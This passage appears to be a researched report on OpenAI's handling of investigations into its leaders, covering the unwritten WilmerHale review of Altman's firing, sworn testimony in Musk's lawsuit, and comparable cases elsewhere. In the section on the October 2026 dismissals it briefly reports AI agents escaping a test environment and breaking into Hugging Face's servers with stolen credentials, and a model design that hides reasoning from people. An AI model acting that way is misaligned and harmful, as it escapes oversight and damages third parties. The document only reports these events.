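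Any of the later directors could settle the matter by saying whether a briefing took place. Privilege protects what the lawyers told the board, but it does not usually stop a director from answering that question.

Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the review could lead to what one of them, whom the journalists did not name, called "a need for another investigation". This is weaker than a demand for one, but it suggests that the new board's unanimity of March 2024 had not lasted, or that it never extended to the people who joined afterwards.

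Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released his friendly emails with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. His resignation was unrelated to the review, but it left Taylor as the only serving director who, on everyone's account, heard WilmerHale's findings. Summers and the lawyers still remember the findings, but they owe OpenAI confidentiality and can't simply tell the public.

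### What a document would have changed

People can copy a document and pass it on. Sutskever sent his memos to the other directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to thezvi, but they still circulated in Silicon Valley and reached two reporters. Someone could also leak an oral briefing, but readers would have to trust the leaker's memory and motives, as they have had to trust the unnamed sources in this dispute.

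An American company that withholds a document as privileged in a lawsuit normally has to list it for the other side, with its date and author. Musk's lawyers would therefore have known about a written report and could have asked the judge to order its release. If a court had received the report under seal, news organisations could later have asked to unseal it. To find out what was said in an oral briefing, an opponent has to question the people who were present, and the company's lawyers can object to almost every question about what those people heard.

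The lack of a written report has a less obvious effect inside the company, but one that may matter more. Suppose a director who joined in 2025 has to vote on whether to give Altman a large block of shares, and wants to know what the lawyers concluded about his candour. With no report to read, the director would have to ask Taylor, who would be recalling conversations from early 2024 about a chief executive he has defended in public ever since. The director could ask WilmerHale for a fresh briefing, but the lawyers would be working from old notes, and nobody could check whether the second briefing matched the first.

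Without a written report, readers cannot check OpenAI's summary against the lawyers' findings. If OpenAI softened the findings, only the people who heard the lawyers present them would know.

There are respectable reasons for reporting the findings orally, apart from the SEC's interest in OpenAI. Taylor and Summers could interrupt the lawyers and ask how sure they were, which is useful when judging someone's honesty from many small incidents. A written sentence such as "he misled the board on several occasions" would have looked much starker in a newspaper than it might have sounded in a meeting where the lawyers could explain their doubts. An oral report was also less risky than a written one for employees who had criticised their boss.

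Most of these are reasons not to publish, however, and OpenAI could have kept a written report confidential. That would have protected witnesses' names from the public just as well, and future directors could still have read the report. Having no report at all also protects a company from leaks and from a judge or regulator ordering it to hand one over. This benefits OpenAI but disadvantages everyone who might later have a legitimate reason to see the findings.

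The prior board had said just as little, and both boards lost some credibility as a result. Farrow said the prior board's members gave one phrase about candour and then would not take calls, following legal advice that some of them now consider bad. Satya Nadella, whose company had put billions into OpenAI, could not find out why they had fired his main partner. Some investors who fought to bring Altman back told Farrow they would have been more worried if they had known the full allegations.

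Farrow's other example of poor record-keeping at OpenAI concerns Holden Karnofsky, a director who objected to the capped-profit structure when the company was adopting it. thezvi quotes the article as saying that, according to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and the minutes show an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI disputes this. It gave the journalists the minutes and said several employees remember him abstaining.

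People can at least have that argument, because two conflicting records from the time exist. But if Taylor and Summers ever remember WilmerHale's findings differently, the lawyers' notes may be the only record to check their memories against.

### Enron and WorldCom

In his interview, Farrow contrasted the review with the Enron and WorldCom investigations, which WilmerHale's predecessor firm had worked on and which ended in published reports of hundreds of pages.

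Enron, an energy company, set up a special committee in October 2001 under William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, who joined the board to lead it. In a report of about 200 pages dated 1 February 2002, the committee found that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with Enron, and that such deals had helped the company overstate its profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. The committee criticised Enron's board. It also identified the important witnesses and records it had been unable to get, which OpenAI has never done for its review.

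The inquiry took about three months, the same as WilmerHale's at OpenAI, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the absence of a report.

The WorldCom report, released in June 2003, is longer, at more than 300 pages. Three directors who had joined the telephone company after the fraud came to light described more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. They blamed, among others, former chief executive Bernard Ebbers and a board that had deferred to him.

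The comparison is too weak to show that the firm had a standard and dropped it for OpenAI. Enron and WorldCom were bankrupt listed companies whose shareholders had lost billions, and prosecutors and Congress were already investigating, so there was little left to keep secret. OpenAI was a private company with a growing business, and nobody had shown that it had committed fraud. The client also decides what form the findings take, so the difference reflects Taylor and Summers's choice more than the law firm's habits.

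The older reports show that a committee can describe the conduct of named executives at length while lawsuits are under way, without waiting for a court to establish the facts. They also show that a law firm's findings can be published.

### The Washington football team

An investigation of Washington's National Football League team, now called the Commanders, is closer to OpenAI's case in one important way, because the team's owner, Dan Snyder, still held his position when it ended, as Altman did. In July 2020 The Washington Post reported that fifteen women who had worked for the team alleged sexual harassment. The team hired the lawyer Beth Wilkinson to investigate, and the league soon took over supervising her work.

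A year later the league fined the team $10 million and published a short account of its bad workplace. Wilkinson had reported her findings orally. Roger Goodell, the league's commissioner, said this was to protect witnesses who had been promised confidentiality, although some of the women who had spoken to her wanted the findings made public.

A committee of the House of Representatives then obtained Wilkinson's original engagement letter, which called for a written report, so somebody had later changed the plan. OpenAI has not released its engagement letter with WilmerHale, so outsiders cannot tell whether Taylor and Summers wanted oral findings from the start or decided on them after hearing from the lawyers. Deciding afterward would be much more awkward for them than deciding at the start, which would look like routine caution.

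In February 2022, after the oral report, Tiffani Johnston, a former employee, told members of Congress that Snyder had harassed her. The league hired Mary Jo White, a former chair of the SEC, and this time promised to publish the result. White's 23-page report appeared in July 2023. She upheld Johnston's account and found that the team had kept revenue it should have shared with other clubs. The league fined Snyder $60 million.

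The second report did not reveal what Wilkinson had found, because White was investigating different allegations, so even a new public inquiry can leave the old findings undisclosed. The league published White's report on the day the other owners approved the sale of the team, when Snyder was leaving. Ebbers had left WorldCom long before its report appeared, and Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had resigned the week before Powers finished. In both cases where the findings stayed oral, at Washington in 2021 and at OpenAI, the person under scrutiny was staying. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but a board would understandably rather publish criticism of someone it no longer has to work with.

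The Washington comparison is weakest on the subject matter and on who had authority. Women describing sexual harassment have a much stronger claim to privacy than executives describing what their boss told the board, so Goodell had a better reason for secrecy than OpenAI did. The league could also fine Snyder and order a second inquiry without his consent. OpenAI belongs to no league, so its own board would ordinarily have to decide whether to reopen a review that its chairman had overseen.

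## What witnesses said under oath about the firing

With no written report to consult, outsiders have learned most about the firing from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Lawyers deposed Ilya Sutskever on 1 October 2025, before the trial. He and Altman testified in court in Oakland, California, in May 2026, and jurors watched recorded testimony by Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Most of them had talked about the firing before, but not while facing an opposing lawyer's questions and possible prosecution for lying.

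### Sutskever's memos

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum post, reproduces long stretches of the questioning. Sutskever said he had been discussing Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, when one of them, he thought most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to the three of them in a disappearing email because he was worried about a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

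The first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever confirmed that he had believed this at the time and had wanted the board to fire Altman.

He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman, which probably explains why the press reported different page counts. The Altman memo alone is 52 pages, and the roughly seventy pages that Farrow and Marantz described in The New Yorker may well include both memos.

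Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he prepared the memo after directors asked him for evidence. The headline of Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* instead describes him as spending a year building the memo.

Most of that evidence came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought she had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him how he knew each thing in the memo and whom he had checked it with.

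| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought of a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| The startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what the executive Brad Lightcap told her | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
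| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | – |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo, and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain employees. He didn't know whether anyone had, and he didn't recall discussing it with the other directors.

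The safety review is the most important of these. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, though in 2023 he had thought he knew. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

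The memo may still be accurate, since Murati had taken part in many of the conversations she described, and screenshots are better evidence than memory. But the directors had less independent confirmation than they may have thought. Toner said in 2024 that two executives had come to the board with damning accounts of Altman. They were probably Sutskever and Murati, and much of what Sutskever told the directors came from Murati.

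Sutskever's interests could have biased his testimony in either direction. When he testified at the trial, he still owned a stake in OpenAI that he estimated at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reasons to go easy on the company, yet he confirmed that the memo's central accusation had been his honest view in 2023. But he also now runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that competes with OpenAI for researchers.

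Eddy also asked Sutskever about the review. He said the law firm had interviewed him, though he could not remember its name, and that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When she asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge it. OpenAI had never named the people WilmerHale interviewed, so his answer confirms that the lawyers heard from the author of the memos.

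### Murati, Toner and McCauley

Murati's testimony covers some of what Sutskever's did not, because she described her own dealings with Altman. In a recording that jurors saw on 6 May, she said it worried her that Altman would tell a colleague one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also accused him of creating chaos and of sometimes deceiving her and others.

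Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk instead. That looks like a slip, because the rest of Murati's reported testimony was about Altman, and Bloomberg Government agrees that she said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Murati has since founded her own AI company, so she too is a competitor. But she had made similar complaints while she still worked for Altman, when they could only have hurt her career.

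She testified about how Altman treated his executives. Toner and McCauley were the better witnesses on the separate question of whether he misled the board.

Toner said in her video testimony that the events leading to the firing began when Sutskever confided his concerns. She told jurors there had been "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the directors had discussed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. She had said the same in 2024, but not under oath.

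Sutskever's deposition complicates Toner's earlier claim that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, had discussed her possible departure with Altman, and had at one point supported it. Some opposition to Toner was therefore real. Altman could still have lied about what another director thought, as The Wall Street Journal's sources described, but Sutskever's testimony makes an honest misunderstanding more plausible.

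McCauley had been a director since 2018. She said the board's concerns fell into "buckets" of resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She was speaking from first-hand knowledge, as she had heard what Altman told the board. She was relying on others when she said his dishonesty had spread through a "toxic culture" of people copying him. She also described reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees after the firing to say there had been "an evil coup".

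Toner and McCauley have no reported financial stake in the outcome, but they had strong reason to want jurors to think the firing was justified. Both had lost their board seats over it, and many people had called it a blunder.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, also had doubts about Altman's candour. She left the board in 2023, before the firing, so she did not have to defend that decision. Her main example was a proposal that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Wang's live updates from the first half of the trial (2026) report that the deal gave her a bad feeling because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. But Altman and Brockman had disclosed their investments and did not vote, so this suggests a questionable deal more than a lie. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and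 has worked for three of his companies, which makes her the least independent of the former directors who testified.

### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman paused and said, "I think so." Quartz (2026) reports that he quickly changed his answer to an unqualified yes.

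Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes him attributing the firing to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and saying he was "not trying to deceive the board". California Insider quotes him adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

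This is a denial of intent, so it leaves open whether the directors received false information. A chief executive can mislead a board through carelessness or by telling each person what they want to hear. Testing the denial would have required asking Altman what he knew when he made particular statements, such as those to the directors about safety reviews. Press accounts mostly record questions about his character, though Molo did challenge one specific statement. Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. That resembles Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, except that he was addressing the Senate committee rather than the board.

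Altman had more to lose than any other witness because he was a defendant and Musk wanted the court to remove him. Only Altman knows directly what he intended, so he and the directors were probably bound to contradict each other flatly.

Altman testified that one of his main conditions for returning was that the old board leave and that its replacement be "stable" and "would work with me". Most chief executives would want the same after such a week, but the condition is awkward because two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, went on to oversee the investigation of his conduct.

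### Nadella and Taylor

Satya Nadella testified on 11 May and denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said that, to stabilise OpenAI, Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and made plans to hire Altman and his staff if necessary. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board. Both descriptions could be fair. Nadella did not need to demand anything once nearly every employee had a job offer from Microsoft, and court filings show his executives discussing who should sit on the board.

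Nadella had no inside knowledge of why the directors fired Altman, because they had refused to explain the decision to him. His company was also a co-defendant, accused of helping OpenAI breach its charitable duties.

Taylor testified after Nadella and Sutskever. He knows more about WilmerHale's findings than any other serving director, but he seems to have said little new about the firing, and news coverage of his testimony focused on a takeover offer led by Musk. The pretrial order also barred him from citing WilmerHale's review to the jury. If he repeated his earlier confidence in Altman, the press gave it little coverage.

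### Checking the summary against the testimony

The testimony strongly supports WilmerHale's finding that trust broke down. Altman himself has now said so under oath in almost the same words. The witnesses also gave the cause, which OpenAI left out: the directors had come to believe Altman was lying to them and to his executives. This testimony also fits the prior board's November 2023 statement, so WilmerHale was probably right that the statement accurately gave the board's reasons.

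The finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security is harder to assess. No witness is reported to have testified that the board fired Altman because a particular model was dangerous. Sutskever's memo puts even the GPT-4 Turbo episode under the heading of lying. But Sutskever told jurors that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World. McCauley said doubts about the board's control were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

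The testimony complicates the finding but does not refute it. At least two of the four directors cared whether Altman was honest partly because of safety concerns. A reader who took OpenAI's summary to mean that safety had nothing to do with the firing would have been misled, and Taylor and Summers encouraged that reading in their 2024 reply in The Economist.

Sutskever's testimony strongly supports OpenAI's account of a hurried process, because he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and voted to do it, yet still called the process "rushed". He blamed this on the board's inexperience. He described people nobody had interviewed, which matches the finding that there was no full inquiry, and he chose to keep the memo from Altman, which matches the finding that Altman had no chance to respond. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which supports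 WilmerHale's conclusion that the directors did not foresee the upheaval.

Taylor's statement that the prior directors acted in good faith holds up fairly well. Sutskever believed the information he acted on, and he was attacking the head of a company in which he held valuable equity. But he admitted that he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and several departures from the board during 2023 gave him the opening. His belief could still have been sincere, but the waiting does mean that he had largely made up his mind before anyone assembled the evidence.

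Eddy hinted in questioning that the directors had a worse motive. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it. The other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all as he remembered it, but the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. The episode reflects poorly on the directors' judgement, but by then they were looking for a way to keep OpenAI running without Altman, so what they considered after the vote is weak evidence of why they fired him.

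Sutskever also confirmed an allegation in the employees' letter. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly, and he disagreed with her at the time. Her answer suggests that she sincerely put the mission ahead of the company.

The witnesses said almost nothing about WilmerHale's most disputed conclusion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour to testify about nonprofit governance, came closest to addressing it. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to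 be safe.

Schizer's answer implies a much stricter standard than OpenAI's summary does. But he was answering a hypothetical question and took its facts as given, and Sutskever, whose memo had raised the matter, admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. OpenAI's governance expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong, although the reported examples concern OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and with its own subsidiary.

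The reported testimony also did little to explain why the board removed Brockman as a director. Jurors heard a lot about his private journal, but that was mostly about money and the company's early years.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late, which had nothing to do with the firing. The nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

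A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which usually runs from when the person suing knew, or should have known, of the harm. Musk's two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had limits of two and three years, as The Ringer (2026) explains. He sued in 2024 over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which had begun years earlier. Because jurors found that he had missed the deadlines, they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026).

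The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had been honest with the prior board, and it probably would not have done so even if Musk had sued in time. Jurors would then have had to decide whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust, and Altman's dealings with his directors were mainly evidence about his credibility. They could have disbelieved much of what he said and still ruled for OpenAI, for example because they thought Musk's donations came with no binding conditions.

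OpenAI kept its chief executive and its plans for a public share offering, but Altman's reputation suffered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that he had "hardly emerged unscathed" after so many witnesses had called him dishonest.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A Decoder headline says he has appealed, but the article says only that he announced he would. No reliable report seems to confirm that he had filed an appeal by early December 2026.

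The appeal would be difficult to win. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Fortune (2026) reports that she also called the deadline a question of fact, on which appeals courts are reluctant to overrule a trial court. If Musk won, the most likely result would be further proceedings on the charitable trust, and a court could again decide them without ruling on what Altman told his directors.

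## How AI companies have handled other investigations close to their leaders

No AI company appears to have published full findings about one of its own executives. DeepMind said nothing publicly about its inquiry into a co-founder until a newspaper reported it, and Google announced policy changes without disclosing what its review had found. By comparison, OpenAI's handling of the WilmerHale review looks fairly ordinary, and in one respect more open, because the company attributed specific conclusions to a named law firm on the day the review ended.

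The nearest exception involves the self-driving startup Otto, which Uber bought in 2016. Before the purchase, the two companies had the investigations firm Stroz Friedberg examine whether Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, had kept files from his previous employer, Google. The firm's detailed report became public the following year, but only after Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber and the courts rejected the argument that the report was privileged.

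### DeepMind and Google

In 2019 employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, complained that co-founder Mustafa Suleyman bullied his staff. DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Suleyman went on leave that August, which the company described as time out after a hectic decade. By the end of the year he had taken a job as a vice-president at Google.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the investigation in January 2021. DeepMind and Google then confirmed it and said that Suleyman had since had management training and no longer ran large teams. He apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard. The companies did not publish the lawyer's findings.

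DeepMind had a decent reason for discretion, since staff who complain about a manager are often easy to identify. Its account of Suleyman's 2019 leave is harder to defend, because it gave outsiders an innocent explanation and left out the investigation. Still, anyone reading the 2021 statements could tell that the complaints had some substance. OpenAI's summary is much longer, but readers can't tell from it whether the prior board was right about Altman's candour.

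Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff that the company would review what had happened.

In February 2021 Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told employees the review was over. He announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures and said diversity goals would count for more in senior managers' evaluations. Google did not disclose the review's conclusions about the managers involved. Gebru complained that the company was adopting some of what she had asked for without holding anyone accountable.

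Gebru was an employee, but the review also covered decisions by senior managers, including Dean, who had defended Google's position when she left. Dean also announced the outcome, which made the review look less independent than OpenAI's, since Taylor and Summers had at least played no part in Altman's firing. Both companies announced new policies but disclosed very little about what anyone had done. New policies may well be worth having, and a company can adopt them without admitting that a particular manager behaved badly.

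### OpenAI's exit agreements

Two months after OpenAI published the summary, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore his signature.

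Altman's signature does not prove that his denial was false, because a chief executive can sign a document without noticing every clause. An investigator could have asked who drafted and approved the terms, and whether anyone had explained them to him. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such inquiry, but it stopped using the terms and released former employees from most of the old agreements.

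In July 2024, after anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman for more information about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The senators also raised the possibility that OpenAI might let former staff keep their shares but exclude them from the tender offers in which they could sell. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it did not cancel vested equity, but did not say whether it would exclude former staff from tender offers.

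Senator Chuck Grassley wrote a few days later, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote, citing press coverage that included Toner's account of why the board had fired Altman. By then, according to CapEdge, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling equity.

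The reporting therefore got the terms changed, probably faster than a formal investigation would have. It did not establish whether Altman had known about them, and the only evidence outsiders had on that question was his own statement and his signature.

### Accusations against other executives

Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, later said very little publicly about a senior executive's departure. In January 2026 she announced that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and a co-founder. Drew reported in The Information that she told staff the company had fired him for unethical conduct. About an hour after her public post, Fidji Simo announced that OpenAI had hired him. Simo had joined OpenAI's board with Altman in March 2024 and now ran its applications business.

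Simo also hired Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI evidently saw no obstacle to employing Zoph. Murati may have had good evidence against him, or the two companies may have been fighting over staff. The accusation reached the press, but no findings were published, so nobody outside the companies can judge.

OpenAI was more specific about a senior safety executive whom it fired early in 2026. She had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The stated reason damaged her reputation without giving outsiders any evidence with which to assess it. A company that discloses only the charge can therefore treat someone less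 fairly than one that says nothing.

An internal audit committee at OpenAI has also looked into potential conflicts of interest. In May 2026 James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for the audit committee's records, according to Hoodline's *Comer Puts Sam Altman on the Hot Seat Over OpenAI Money Trail* (2026). Comer was asking about Altman's personal investments. The House Oversight Committee (2026) said it wanted to prevent charitable money from raising the value of companies in which an executive or director held an interest. As with the WilmerHale review, OpenAI had examined questions about its leaders in private, and outsiders wanted to see the results.

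### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after an internal investigation into their conduct. They were safety staff rather than executives or directors, but the case is close to OpenAI's leaders because the three had pressed them to keep the company's AI systems open to outside scrutiny, and because those leaders controlled what the public learned about the investigation.

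Korbak and Balesni had worked on an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two safety groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

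The investigation reportedly began with a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

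The security team found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Greenblatt, which is weak evidence of a leak. People who leak secrets use the setting, but so do many people who don't want private conversations kept on their phones. Sutskever took a similar precaution with his memo about Altman. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the three.

OpenAI's first statement did not name the three researchers. A spokesperson said the company had parted ways with them for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not identify the information or the outside organisation. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's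 infrastructure, which may or may not mean the design of its models.

### What the three researchers answered

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied being The Information's source and argued that the article had hurt their own efforts to get AI companies to agree to limits on designs that hide a model's reasoning.

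They also answered what each of them had heard about the case:

| | What the researcher was reportedly told | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies of the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
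| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang added that the two inboxes appeared as one, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The allegation about the inbox seems to be the only one that OpenAI could easily prove or disprove from its own technical records, and it fits the word "accessing" in the company's first statement.

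Korbak said he heard the reason for his firing in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, but got no details of what he had said or when. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that "nothing was put in writing". The three had also heard rumours of an allegation about a memo prepared for the board. They wrote that nobody at the company had raised it with them, so they had never had a chance to respond. WilmerHale had criticised the prior board for not giving Altman that chance.

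The letter does not settle the case in their favour. If Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, he still shared material, and his former employer might reasonably have thought the rest was confidential. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". This could excuse an honest mistake about the rules, but it also differs sharply from OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. The company could have helped outsiders decide by publishing the relevant policies, which need not have revealed anything about its models.

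### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI replied on 9 October, without giving details, that it had dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation" found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

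The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including giving outside auditors continued access and preserving people's ability to monitor the models.

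Public accounts differ slightly on METR's role in the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. Yet Korbak said that this communication was the only reason he was given, and the statement to NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" such work suggests that the work was at least part of the reason. OpenAI may have had several complaints and mentioned only one to Korbak. A written notice of dismissal would have clarified this.

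Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have reviewed the investigation. The company neither announced that it had hired a law firm nor published a summary of the evidence. The three committees that received the letter could have examined the case, but they belong to OpenAI, and none appears to have published a response.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. The lawmakers had another reason to doubt what OpenAI chose to tell them. Two employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring new models during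 tests, but OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

OpenAI had fired safety staff for alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Those firings also followed an internal investigation, and it was not clear what the two had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers*.

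Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said OpenAI had told him he would have received only a warning if not for a memo he had written about the company's security and shared with directors. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and more than two years later outsiders still have only his account and that denial.

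### Who decides what outsiders learn

The table compares the cases on the same five points. The last row covers a different kind of investigation, into the behaviour of AI agents.

| Case | Who ordered the inquiry | Who conducted it | Scope | Who received the findings | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's firing, 2023–24 | Two new directors | WilmerHale | The firing and related management issues | Those two directors; the rest is disputed | A summary of about 800 words |
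| Suleyman at DeepMind, 2019 | DeepMind | An outside lawyer | Complaints about how he treated staff | Not disclosed | A short statement, after a newspaper report in 2021 |
| Gebru's exit from Google, 2020–21 | Google's chief executive | Google | How she came to leave | Not disclosed | Policy changes |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | No inquiry announced | – | – | – | An apology and new terms |
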